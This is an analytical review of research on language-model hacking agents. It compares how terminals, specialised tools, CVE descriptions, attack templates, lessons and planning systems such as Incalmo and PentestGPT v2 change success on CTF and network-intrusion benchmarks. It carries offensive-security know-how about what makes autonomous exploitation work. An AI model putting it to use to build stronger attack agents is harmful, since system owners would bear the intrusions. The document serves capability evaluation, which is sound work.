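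Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, made a more controlled comparison. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. The researchers ran two models in four scaffolds and counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts:

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands only | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
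| Commands with written reflection and planning | 7 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| The same, with a persistent terminal | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| The same, with web search | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The persistent terminal helped Claude and hurt GPT-4o. Differences of one to three tasks could easily be chance, but there is a possible cause in the logs. In a persistent terminal, the agent has to end each command with a newline, the equivalent of pressing Enter. GPT-4o often left it out, and the terminal kept waiting for input. In one run, GPT-4o took eight more turns to include the newline, then left it out again. Claude included it consistently and used the terminal well, for example by interrupting a network scan that was taking too long. When the researchers broke the tasks into guided steps, the persistent terminal raised the number of final steps Claude solved from seven to 11, while GPT-4o's number went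 from nine to eight.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a task in which the flag was split into encoded pieces. In one run with written reflection, GPT-4o decoded one piece, recognised it as a fragment and kept looking. In three runs without reflection, it submitted a single piece as the whole answer, once without decoding it. The terminal had returned the same file in all four runs, but the model interpreted it correctly only in the run with reflection.

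Newer models also differ in which interface suits them. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares agents that query a decompiler through tools with agents that receive all the decompiled code at once. An agent with all the code doesn't have to find functions and piece them together. Switching to the full code mainly affected open-weight models, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 Pro did worse on one challenge when they received one decompiler's full output instead of the interactive tools.

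### Hacking through a screen

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 36 vulnerable web applications. The agents worked on a Linux system with more than 20 security tools installed and had to find a hidden flag within 30 steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving four of the 36 tasks (11.1%), or six (16.7%) with 100 steps. Claude 4 Opus solved at most two, and Claude 4 Sonnet and both open models solved none. Ren and colleagues see the older Claude's lead as a challenge to the idea that stronger models do better, but a difference of two to four tasks is weak evidence for that.

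The agents could generally read what was on the screen. Ren and colleagues tried adding a text description of the page's elements and, separately, marking the regions of the screenshot, but neither made a significant difference to success. With scores this low, the test could have missed a real difference, but vision also didn't seem to be the main problem in the logs. Agents ran one scanner after another without using the results. They found useful clues, such as a file listing parts of the site, but didn't follow them up. When a tool returned an error, they often switched to another tool instead of fixing the command. They also lost track of login sessions and repeated actions that had already failed.

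Claude 3.5 Sonnet used security tools in about nine out of ten runs but never solved more than two tasks. Ren and colleagues conclude that it recognised when it needed evidence but lacked an effective way to act on it. They also partly blame the tools, whose long, loosely structured output suits people better than models. They recommend output in a fixed format with clear error codes.

HackWorld measures how agents perform when they have to work through a screen. It does not show what a browser adds, because the agents could open other programs and Ren and colleagues did not run a text-based agent on the same 36 tasks. They could have, since all the tasks came from collections that other researchers had built for agents with terminals. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the success rates are weak evidence of what a current agent could do through a screen.

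### Is a terminal enough?

One objection to the case for specialised tools is that a capable model with a terminal can write its own, such as a scanner in Python. On this view, terminal access matters a great deal and the other tools hardly matter.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 penetration-testing systems and tested one of them with both a full and a reduced set of tools. That system scored about the same with each set. When agents lacked a specialised tool, they wrote Python code to do the job, though this worked less well on hard tasks.

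*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) went further and tested three ordinary coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, with no security-specific scaffold. All three used GPT-5 and had no dedicated system for checking attacks in a browser. Out of 104 web-hacking tasks, Codex solved 70 on its first pass, OpenCode 57 and Pi 58. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt didn't improve its score.

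These agents had more than a bare terminal, though, because they ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing that gives access to many specialised tools through text commands. The experiment shows that an agent doesn't need a separate function for each tool, but not that it could do without the tools.

Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. The scaffolds based on Claude Code and Codex, which let the model use a terminal freely, solved 15 tasks each. A scaffold called CAI, with a small fixed set of tools, solved seven. Free use of a terminal may explain some of this gap, but CAI also had limits on spending and on the number of turns, which could explain much of it. Another scaffold gave the model a terminal and four simple tools but solved only ten tasks.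 Those ten included two that neither Claude Code nor Codex solved, so the terminal clearly isn't the only difference between these scaffolds.

Work outside security helps explain why terminals do well. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that agents with a terminal did better on business software than agents with a fixed list of narrow tools. But replacing the terminal with a single function that could send any request to the software preserved nearly all of that advantage. The flexibility of the interface seems to have mattered more than the terminal itself. If that also holds for hacking, replacing a terminal with one very general function would do little to limit an agent.

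How much dedicated tools help also depends on the model. *Lita* (2025), a study of coding agents, reports that strong models did as well or better with only a terminal, while weaker models still needed dedicated tools for editing files and reasoning. In *MCPWorld* (2025), which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, agents succeeded more often when they had a terminal as well as dedicated tools, especially on hard tasks.

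The main result in favor of tools comes from *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026). Adding a layer of structured tools to a plain terminal raised the score on web tasks from 54 to 68 but made no difference on a network of several machines. The gain on web tasks may be due to a weak starting scaffold, since Codex solved 67% of the same web benchmark with an older model and no such layer.

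None of these experiments takes a single hacking agent and removes its browser, terminal and Python interpreter one at a time. A proper test would be difficult because researchers would also have to stop the agent from starting Python or a browser through the terminal. There is good evidence that an agent needs some way to run things and see the results, but without such a test there is no basis for ranking the three tools.

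### When every agent has the tools

Lu and Chen's study shows that agents with plenty of tools can still fail. All four of their agents had a debugger and other analysis programs installed, and three of them (OpenCode, EnIGMA and the original Cybench agent) used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenCode crashed the target program in all ten tasks, for a total of $8.58. EnIGMA did so in five, for $21.06, and the Cybench agent in five, for $49.34.

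EnIGMA's special commands for debugging and decompiling gave it no visible advantage over a general coding agent. Lu and Chen suspect that the two older scaffolds did worse because they cut off old history, so the model had to repeat its analysis. Each task was run only once, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is large.

Of the 200 runs, 67 failed. Lu and Chen read each failure and divided responsibility among the problems they found. About 69% went to misunderstanding the code or failing to work out what would trigger the flaw, and only 9% to problems calling tools or constructing the input. This suggests that once an agent has decent tools, adding more will fix relatively few of its failures. It doesn't show that tools are unimportant, since every agent had them.

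Lu and Chen also gave the agents extra feedback on coverage, meaning which parts of a program an input reaches. Codex improved from eight tasks to ten and the Cybench agent from five to six, while EnIGMA fell from five to three. Coverage often didn't help an agent that was wrong about the flaw, because it didn't show which of the agent's assumptions to change.

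## The case that supplied knowledge matters most

A tool can show an agent that an attack failed, but usually not what the agent should have tried instead. Written knowledge might supply that information. In 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of real vulnerabilities when given a description of each one, and 7% without the descriptions.

That result is easy to misread, because retrieval can put three very different kinds of text into an agent's context:

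- Reference text explains a method in general. An article on SQL injection is useful against any website with that kind of flaw, but doesn't identify the websites that have one.
- A flaw description, such as a CVE description, concerns one particular target.
- Lessons are notes from earlier runs, on the same target or on others.

Anyone can download reference text, but a description of a flaw exists only after somebody has found and published the flaw, and lessons come only from earlier attempts. An experiment with one of these kinds of knowledge is poor evidence about the other two.

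### The one-day study

For their April 2024 study of one-day vulnerabilities, Fang and colleagues collected 15 flaws in real software, including websites, Python packages and a program that isolates applications from each other on a server. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent resembled the group's website-hacking agent but could also search the web. It had no separate planning component.

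With the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, and succeeded in 40% of all attempts. The nine other models and two vulnerability scanners exploited none, although the scanners couldn't run on several of the targets. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the flaws.

The fall from 13 to one measures how much it helped GPT-4 to know where to look. It had the same training, tools and web search in both conditions, so it could read about general methods either way. Many vulnerability disclosures contain no attack instructions, and even with a description the agent had to work out the steps itself. Without one, it had to search a whole application for a flaw of unknown type and location, which is a much larger task.

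Web search makes it harder to tell how much the descriptions themselves helped. An agent that knows which flaw to look for can search for it by name and may find a detailed analysis or even working attack code. Fang and colleagues don't report what the agent searched for, so a description may have helped more by giving the agent a search term than through the other information it contained.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases (33.3%), but it exploited only one of the five. This might suggest that knowing the flaw isn't enough. However, the 33.3% counts any flaw that the agent identified at least once in five attempts, and an agent that identifies a flaw in one attempt gets one chance to exploit it. Suppose it had one chance at each of the five flaws and succeeded at its usual rate of 40%. It would exploit two on average, and its chance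 of exploiting one or none would be

0.6^5 + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6^4 ≈ 0.34

So, given this result, the descriptions may have helped only by pointing to the flaw. A description also removes doubt, whereas an agent that has only guessed the right flaw has less reason to keep trying it after a failure.

Some of the loss came from poor searching. On one target, the agent without a description listed several kinds of attack, then typically chose one and tried variations on it without returning to the list. The agent took about as many actions without descriptions (21.3 on average) as with them (24.3), even though it had far more to explore. Fang and colleagues suspect that the context length limit was partly responsible and suggest that better planning would help. If they are right, a good search plan could replace part of what the description provided.

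The cost of a successful attack also depends heavily on the description. With descriptions, a run cost $3.52 on average, which works out to $8.80 per success. At the same price per run, five attempts at each of the 15 flaws without descriptions would cost $264 and exploit one flaw.

### Smaller gaps in later tests

Later tests found smaller gains from flaw descriptions. *CVE-Bench* tests agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications, with and without the CVE description. Given five attempts, agents using GPT-4o exploited at most 25% of the flaws with descriptions and 13% without. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best score with descriptions, but its results and conclusion give 25%.) In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a simple agent with four other models on a later version of the same tasks. Given four attempts, the models exploited 24% to 35% of the flaws with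 descriptions and 15% to 20% without.

The gap is smaller partly because GPT-4o failed on three quarters of the flaws even when given descriptions of them. A description saves an agent from having to find the flaw, but that helps little if the agent can't carry out the attack.

How a test scores success also affects how much a description of the flaw helps. *CVE-Bench* accepts any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator, whichever flaw the agent used. Over five attempts, one of its three agents, AutoGPT, did slightly better without descriptions than with them, because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. In the 2024 study, the agent had to exploit the particular flaw the researchers had chosen, which makes the description more valuable than it would be to an attacker who would accept any way in.

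*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) most cleanly separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. Reconnaissance is the stage when an attacker gathers information about a target. The researchers ran five open-source hacking agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 known web vulnerabilities. Each agent first had to identify the target's flaw by its CVE number. If the agent got this wrong, the researchers supplied the correct number and let it continue to the attack. They repeated the test with a knowledge base of verified attack templates for known flaws.

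Without the knowledge base, the agents identified 48% to 58% of the flaws. They exploited 48% to 66% once any missing numbers had been filled in. In 51 cases an agent missed the flaw but exploited it after receiving the number. Subtracting those cases gives an estimate of what the agents would have done alone. Added up over the five agents, the results are:

| Information supplied | Flaws exploited |
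|---|---|
| None | 91 of 250 (36%) |
| CVE number, if the agent missed it | 142 of 250 (57%) |
| CVE number if missed, plus attack templates | 188 of 250 (75%) |

The best agent reached 66% with only the correct CVE numbers and 90% when it also had the templates. In the paper's abstract, the 90% appears as the upper result "with accurate vulnerability context", which sounds like the effect of naming the flaw alone.

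The agents exploited 68% of the flaws they had identified and 44% of those they had missed, so flaws that were harder to find also tended to be harder to exploit. The 36% figure may be too low, because an agent that found the weak spot but gave the wrong catalogue number was counted as having missed it. Even so, these agents depended much less on being told the flaw than GPT-4 did in 2024.

The templates also raised the share of flaws the agents identified from 54% to 87%. They are closer to worked answers than to a textbook, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their results show how much the models depend on existing attack templates. The gain from 57% to 75% is therefore evidence about attacks on known flaws, but only weak evidence about attacks on flaws that nobody has published.

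### What reference text adds

The February 2024 website experiment left open whether its general documents taught GPT-4 something new or reminded it of what it already knew.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. They turned 1,084 write-ups, in which people explain how they solved a CTF task, into 1,996 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions without the options. GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 50.7% of the open ones. Guessing inflates the first figure somewhat, but the model could often recognise the right technique in a list when it couldn't produce it from a description of the situation. A document that merely mentions the technique could therefore help.

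The same researchers built an agent, CTFAgent, that retrieves techniques at two points. When the agent reads a program's code, the system looks for similar code in past write-ups. When the agent proposes an attack, the system looks for write-ups of similar attacks. CTFAgent also has better tools than earlier agents, including a stronger decompiler and the ability to exchange messages with a server line by line. Ji and colleagues removed the retrieval and the better tools in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo:

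| Agent | Solved, InterCode (100 tasks) | Solved, NYU CTF Bench (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent for each benchmark | 39 | 8 |
| CTFAgent with better tools only | 59 | 13 |
| CTFAgent with retrieval only | 61 | 8 |
| CTFAgent with both | 73 | 18 |

On InterCode, the agent solved 14 fewer tasks without retrieval and 12 fewer without the better tools, which is effectively a tie. On the harder NYU tasks, the tools mattered more. Each configuration had one attempt per task, so differences of a few tasks could be luck.

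On InterCode, the full agent failed to identify the flaw in 18 tasks. Removing retrieval raised this to 24, and removing the better tools instead raised it to 31. These counts don't fit well with Ji and colleagues' conclusion that the better tools mainly helped with exploiting flaws, while retrieval also helped with identifying them. An agent that can't read a program properly has trouble working out what is wrong with it, so tools can supply knowledge too.

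In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) added retrieval to a stronger agent and tested it on the same 200 NYU tasks. Their main database held 1,298 write-ups, and they left out those from the competition that supplied the test tasks. A model checked whether each retrieved document was relevant, wrote a hint from it, and then checked that the document supported the hint.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19% of the tasks without retrieval, 21% with it, and 22% when the system could also follow links between related concepts. The 22% score is the best of several configurations and only six more tasks out of 200 than without retrieval, a difference that could be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each gained one percentage point with retrieval. GPT-4.1 fell from 13.5% to 11.5%, and DeepSeek V3 fell from 3% to 2%.

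The choice of text mattered as much as having retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks when a database of code snippets replaced the write-ups, and 16% when a collection of attack inputs replaced them. It solved 15.5% with all three databases together, less than with no retrieval. Irrelevant results are a likely cause, since only 43.8% of the retrieved documents passed the relevance check even in the main configuration.

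The score fell to 17% when the hints went to the part of the agent that plans instead of the part that carries out each step. Shao and colleagues suggest that planning relies on a model's general ability, while carrying out a step requires specific details that a document can supply.

### 180 runs with four amounts of documentation

The closest recent equivalent to the 2024 document test comes from a team at Florida State University. Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026), in *STRIATUM-CTF*, gave an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 four different amounts of documentation. The agent attempted 15 CTF tasks three times under each condition, making 180 runs. Much of the same team then reanalysed the runs as a test of Agent Skills, the folders of instructions described earlier. That paper is Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*. The results were:

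| Documentation | Tokens | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier work | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Attack templates and a step-by-step method | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| All of these, plus guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The agent had all its documentation in context from the start, whereas an agent with real Agent Skills loads each skill when it needs it.

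Success rose at every step, by 8.9 percentage points in total. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the paper's title presents it as a failure to help. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference shows how little the experiment can rule out. The standard error is

√(0.778 × 0.222 / 45 + 0.867 × 0.133 / 45) ≈ 0.080

which gives an interval of 8.9 ± 15.7 points, or −6.8 to +24.6. This range includes no effect and a slightly harmful effect. It also includes 16.2 points, which Chacko and colleagues cite as the average benefit of Skills in SkillsBench, a set of 84 tasks from 11 fields.

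An experiment would need nearly 290 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8.9 points from full documentation. This experiment had 45 per condition, and they weren't independent, because each task accounted for three of them. Chacko and colleagues say they haven't shown that the effect is zero.

The agent solved nine of the 15 tasks every time under every condition, so 108 of the 180 runs could not show a difference. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in eight of 18 runs with only tool descriptions and 12 of 18 with full documentation. Three of the four additional successes came from a single memory-corruption task, which the agent solved in all three runs with full documentation and never otherwise. Without that task, the totals would be 35 of 42 with only tool descriptions and 36 of 42 with full documentation.

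### Feedback or easy tasks

Chacko and colleagues propose that feedback from tools can replace written guidance. An agent with poor feedback needs instructions because it can't tell when it has gone wrong. If its tools respond quickly, consistently and in a clear format, it can find and correct its mistakes, and it no longer needs most of the instructions. Their agent's tools used the Model Context Protocol and returned structured results, and a CTF task gives an unambiguous signal of success.

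If the hypothesis is right, documents will help more when the agent gets raw terminal output instead of structured results. The 180 runs can't test this, because the agent had the same tools in all of them.

A simpler explanation is that the tasks were too easy. The agent already succeeded in 78% of runs without guidance, so no document could have added more than 22 percentage points. Chacko and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out and say that testing it would require harder tasks.

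The CTFAgent results allow a rough check of the feedback hypothesis because they vary both retrieval and tools. On InterCode, retrieval helped the original agent solve 22 more tasks and the agent with better tools solve 14 more, as the hypothesis predicts. On the NYU tasks, the original agent gained none and the agent with better tools gained five, contrary to the hypothesis. The original agents also differed from CTFAgent in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of better tools.

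Yu and colleagues' results also count against a strong version of the hypothesis. The agent that gained most from attack templates, going from 66% to 90%, was built around the Model Context Protocol. However, templates for known flaws may contain details that feedback would never reveal, and the hypothesis allows for documents to help in that case.

### When lessons mislead

Extra documentation sometimes seemed to make the Florida State agent worse. In one task, it had to recover a PIN by measuring how long a program took to respond to different guesses. It succeeded in two of three runs with the attack templates, but in only one of three when it also had the lessons and guides. Chacko and colleagues attribute the drop to the lessons steering the agent towards symbolic execution, a way of calculating which inputs will take a program to a given point. That method had worked on earlier tasks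 but does not help with measuring time.

Hugglestone and colleagues give a different account in the original paper. They report that the agent fell back on symbolic execution whenever it lacked guidance on timing attacks. It also failed all three runs without lessons. The supposed harm amounts to one run, so the case is only a plausible example of a misleading lesson.

In the same experiment, on a task that involved analysing a device's power use, the agent succeeded in all three runs with only the tool descriptions, but in just one of three with full documentation. The lessons alone did not hurt performance on this task, so the amount of text may have been the problem. The experimenter noted that, with the most documentation, the agent sometimes "forgets things and ignores instructions".

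Fan and colleagues ran a larger test of lessons, using a method called ACE that keeps a written playbook and updates it as the agent works through different targets. Their main table compares ACE's scores from four attempts per task with the same agent's scores from 16 attempts without a playbook, which is unfair to ACE. When both had four attempts, the playbook lowered the score in nine of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, raised it in six and left one unchanged. Lessons from one target often don't apply to the next, since even two flaws of the same type can need different tools and steps.

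Notes about the target itself are more promising. Fan and colleagues also ran ACE with a separate playbook for each target and 16 attempts, using the model Kimi K2.5. Compared with 16 attempts without notes, this raised the score from 39.6% to 43.2% on the NYU tasks and from 20% to 27.5% on CVE-Bench without descriptions, but lowered it from 60.6% to 54.5% on a set of penetration tests. Their own system, CyberEvolver, did better on all three. After each failed attempt, it revises the agent's instructions, its handling of tool output and its stored knowledge. Across four models, it beat 16 independent attempts by an average of 13.6 points, but because it changes more than stored knowledge, the gain can't be credited to knowledge alone.

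### Why documents mattered more in 2024

In February 2024, taking six documents away from GPT-4 roughly halved its success at hacking websites. Two years later, taking away nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's documentation lowered its score by nine points.

These results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4 had succeeded in 42.7% of its attempts, so if the documents accounted for half of that, they added about 21 percentage points. That is within the 2026 interval, which extends to 24.6. Both experiments used only 15 tasks, so the true effect could have been the same in both years.

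Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap too. Without documents, GPT-4 had much more room to improve than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had little. On the six tasks that the newer agent didn't always solve, full documentation was associated with a gain of 22 points, very close to the estimate for 2024. However, 18 runs per condition are too few to rely much on this match.

Newer models may also know more of what the documents contain, or recall it better without a reminder. Some of this is memory of the test tasks themselves. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison of one agent on old CTF tasks and in live competitions, which found 71 cases of memorisation. Excluding them lowered the average success rate by 29%. Eight of the 15 Florida State tasks came from public tutorials or picoCTF, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have seen solutions in training. An agent that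 remembers the solution doesn't need a guide, but it would still need one for an unfamiliar target.

Better feedback is the least certain of the explanations. GPT-4 also received the results of its actions in 2024, and neither experiment varied the quality of the feedback. To separate the effect of feedback from that of model knowledge, researchers would have to run an older and a newer model on the same difficult, unpublished tasks, with and without documents, and with both structured and raw tool output.

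## The case that planning matters most

In the one-day study, GPT-4 sometimes stuck with one kind of attack after listing several. It needed a better way to decide when to give up on an attack and what to try next. More tools or documents might not have helped.

Researchers who think planning matters most expect this kind of failure to become more common as attacks get longer. Breaking into one website may take ten steps, while moving through a company's network can take a hundred. In an attack that long, a password found at the fifth step may not be useful until the sixtieth.

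### Ways of planning

The simplest kind of planning is keeping a history. Histories soon grow too long, so many scaffolds have the model summarise older steps. Other scaffolds store facts such as machine names and passwords in a database outside the context and retrieve only those needed for the current step.

An agent can also write a plan before it acts. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared ten hacking systems, including their own, in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*. In most of them, a language model maintained a written structure, such as a tree of possible attacks or a summary of the situation. These plans are easy to set up, but they often become contradictory or incoherent over a long attack.

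In classical planning, a conventional program makes the plan instead. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can work, and effects, which become true afterwards. The program searches for a chain of actions in which earlier effects satisfy later preconditions, and it will find one if one exists. That guarantee holds only if the program has every relevant fact about the target, and attackers rarely have them all. Wang and colleagues use a language model to update the program's facts during the attack.

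Some scaffolds divide the work among several agents. One agent tracks the whole attack, and each of the others handles one part in its own shorter context. Other scaffolds have the model choose high-level tasks, such as "scan this network", and leave the exact commands to another component. Others search a tree of options, which means they keep several possible attacks open, score them, and return to an earlier one when the current one goes badly.

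### Thirty short tasks

A planner doesn't always let an agent solve more tasks. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, started with a simple agent that used GPT-5, a terminal and Python. They then added an evaluator, a second model call that could reject an action before it ran. Finally they added a planner, which explored the website and wrote a plan for the other two to follow. Each version attempted 30 web-hacking tasks three times:

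| Agent | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Successful runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 19 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 |
| With evaluator | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 |
| With evaluator and planner | 19 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 |

Agents with the planner and evaluator succeeded more consistently but didn't solve more tasks. An attacker with three tries at each target would have broken into 19 with any of these agents. An attacker with only one try would have done somewhat better with the planner, though the rise from 45 successful runs to 53 could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −6 to +23 percentage points.

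The full version cost less mainly because it wasted fewer steps. When the simple agent failed, it tended to try one plausible but irrelevant idea after another. The agent with a planner more often detected that its plan was wrong and stopped. However, it was slower, averaging 15 minutes a run compared with six.

Changing the model made much more difference. The simple agent solved only nine tasks with the older GPT-4.1. But these tasks were short, with successful runs averaging about 11 steps, so they are a poor test of whether planning matters on long attacks.

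### Thirty-seven networks out of forty

The most striking result in favour of planning comes from much longer attacks. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The agent had to steal data in ten of them and gain full control of important machines in the rest. These targets generally weren't reachable from outside, so the agent had to break into one machine and use it to reach others, a technique known as lateral movement.

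Each agent had five attempts at each network, of up to 75 minutes each. It succeeded on a network if it took at least one key asset, meaning a target machine or dataset, in any attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on three of the 40 networks when it issued ordinary shell commands, and on 37 when it chose high-level tasks through a system called Incalmo.

Taking one asset in five attempts is a fairly easy standard, but Incalmo also did far better by stricter measures. It succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks, while the shell agent did so in none. Across the five attempts, Incalmo took at least half of the key assets in 21 networks and all of them in nine. The shell agent never took more than 24%.

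The shell agent was a reasonable baseline. A specialist at a leading AI company had helped write its prompt, and it had done better than the other existing systems in a preliminary test on ten networks. Singer and colleagues studied its logs from the two networks where it did best. Depending on the model, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to any working attack, and 6% to 41% of the relevant ones were wrong. Its context also filled up with detail, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command.

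Incalmo gives the model five tasks to choose from: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search it for information, and copy data out. Separate programs that contain no language model turn each task into commands. The model can also query a record of what it has found and a map of possible routes through the network, so it doesn't have to keep all of this in its context.

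An agent that plans in high-level tasks instead of individual commands has far fewer possible plans to search. If an attack takes 12 commands and the agent chooses each one from ten possibilities, there are 10^12, or a trillion, possible sequences. If the same attack takes four tasks, each chosen from a list of five, there are 5^4, or 625. The difference is smaller in practice because a real agent has some idea of which commands are sensible. A shorter plan also has fewer steps that can go wrong.

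When Singer and colleagues removed the high-level tasks from Incalmo and tried ten models on ten of the networks, no model succeeded on any of them. When they kept the tasks but took away the model's access to the record and the map, Incalmo succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model.

### Planning or built-in expertise?

The main objection to crediting planning with this result is that Incalmo's modules contain a good deal of expert knowledge. When the model issues a command to move to another machine, the module works out a route, finds an existing exploit that fits and runs it. Human experts wrote those steps in advance, so the model gets a working attack as well as a simpler choice. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) object in *Autonomous Adversary* that this hides mistakes in individual commands, which they regard as a main cause of failure in real operations.

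Anthropic, which worked on Incalmo with Carnegie Mellon University, acknowledges that some of Incalmo's tools were built with the test scenarios in mind. Threatening real networks would require new tools. Thirty of the 40 test networks had computer-generated layouts, which makes it less likely that the tools simply contained the answers. But new layouts don't test whether Incalmo can handle unfamiliar flaws.

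The ablation without high-level tasks partly answers the objection. The models in that test still had 19 ready-made actions, including some that ran a particular exploit, and these resembled the ones the modules used. So the models failed even with expert-written attacks available. But the modules also contain expertise about which exploit to use and which machine to launch it from. Removing them took away some planning that human programmers had already done and also made the model's choices more complex.

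A library of attacks wasn't enough by itself either. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, a conventional attack program with more than 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model. It made no real progress on the ten networks and often attacked the machine it started from. The comparison is rough because Caldera's library wasn't written for these networks, but it suggests that something has to choose sensibly among the actions.

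The reverse experiment kept the high-level tasks and replaced the expert-written modules with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent succeeded in none of three networks when Claude replaced all five modules, but in all three when it replaced only the module for moving between machines. This was a small test of an old model, with at most ten interactions per task, but it shows that a sensible plan is of little use if the agent can't carry it out reliably.

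Incalmo fails without its high-level tasks and also without its expert modules, so these results don't show how many of the 37 successes were due to planning. The choice of model seemed to matter less, since the full system succeeded in six to nine of ten networks with each of ten models, including small ones. This suggests that much of the system's success came from its components outside the model.

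Two other planning systems have the same problem, because the structure that makes planning possible also contains expert knowledge. Wang and colleagues report that their classical planner raised success by more than 20% over Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and cut time and cost by more than half. But the planner also came with predefined attack actions. *ZERO-APT* (2026) separates planning from execution and supplies a library of 775 actions, each with preconditions and effects.

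Incalmo's failures are clearer evidence that planning matters, because the model had the modules available but used them badly. The three networks it never broke into required scans from both outside and inside the network, and the models didn't seem to understand that these could give different results. In other networks, the model took one key asset and stopped, although it could have used the map to find routes to more.

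None of the 40 networks had anyone defending it. An agent that scans everything and tries every route could do well there but be caught quickly on a defended network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing agents against active defenders, partly because capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation. The gap between 37 and three also comes from one 2025 model, and newer Claude models have since carried out multistage attacks with only standard tools.

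### Why 200 attempts failed

Another way to judge how important planning is is to read the logs of failed attempts. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, by Gelei Deng and colleagues, analyzes the logs of 200 failures, 40 from each of five older hacking agents. Two researchers classified the failures independently, then settled their disagreements.

They traced 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge. In a typical case, the agent named the right attack but wrote the command incorrectly. They traced the other 58% to planning and lost information:

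| Problem | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one attack | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Failing to connect the stages of an attack | 12% |

The split depended on the length of the task. On web tasks that needed one to three steps, 68% of failures came from missing tools or knowledge. On a network of five machines, where an attack needed five to ten steps, 79% came from planning errors and lost information. The overall figure of 58% therefore depends on the mix of short and long tasks in the sample.

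The way the researchers classified failures may also exaggerate the role of planning on long tasks. They blamed planning when the agent seemed to have the necessary tools and knowledge, which they inferred from its successful tool use earlier in the attempt. But an agent can run a scanner correctly and still not know the attack it needs next. Longer attempts contain more successful tool calls, so the agent looks more competent even when it lacks crucial knowledge.

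Deng and colleagues think the planning failures all happen because agents can't tell how hard a line of attack is while pursuing it. An agent that doesn't know whether it is three steps or thirty from its goal has no good basis for deciding whether to continue.

### A score for difficulty

The same researchers built an agent, PentestGPT v2, that estimates difficulty as it works. It keeps a tree of possible attacks and gives each branch a score between 0 and 1:

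difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the estimated distance to the goal. The model estimates how many steps remain on each branch, and the scaffold rescales the estimates so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In a pilot study, the estimates were off by about four steps on average but ranked the branches in roughly the right order, which is enough for the rescaled score.

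*E* is the strength of the evidence that the branch will work, averaged over the steps so far. A password that has worked scores 1.0, a confirmed flaw with a known exploit scores 0.8, a software version that matches a known flaw scores 0.5, and a guess scores 0.3. The formula uses 1 − *E* because weak evidence makes a branch harder.

*C* is the fraction of the model's context already full. The formula includes it because models follow instructions less reliably as their context fills. *S* is the success rate of earlier actions on the branch, with a small adjustment so that one failure doesn't reduce it to zero. As with the evidence, the formula uses 1 − *S*, so repeated failures raise the score.

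Suppose a branch looks long (*H* = 0.8), the evidence for it is weak (*E* = 0.3), the context is half full (*C* = 0.5) and most actions on it have failed (*S* = 0.2). Then

difficulty = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.71

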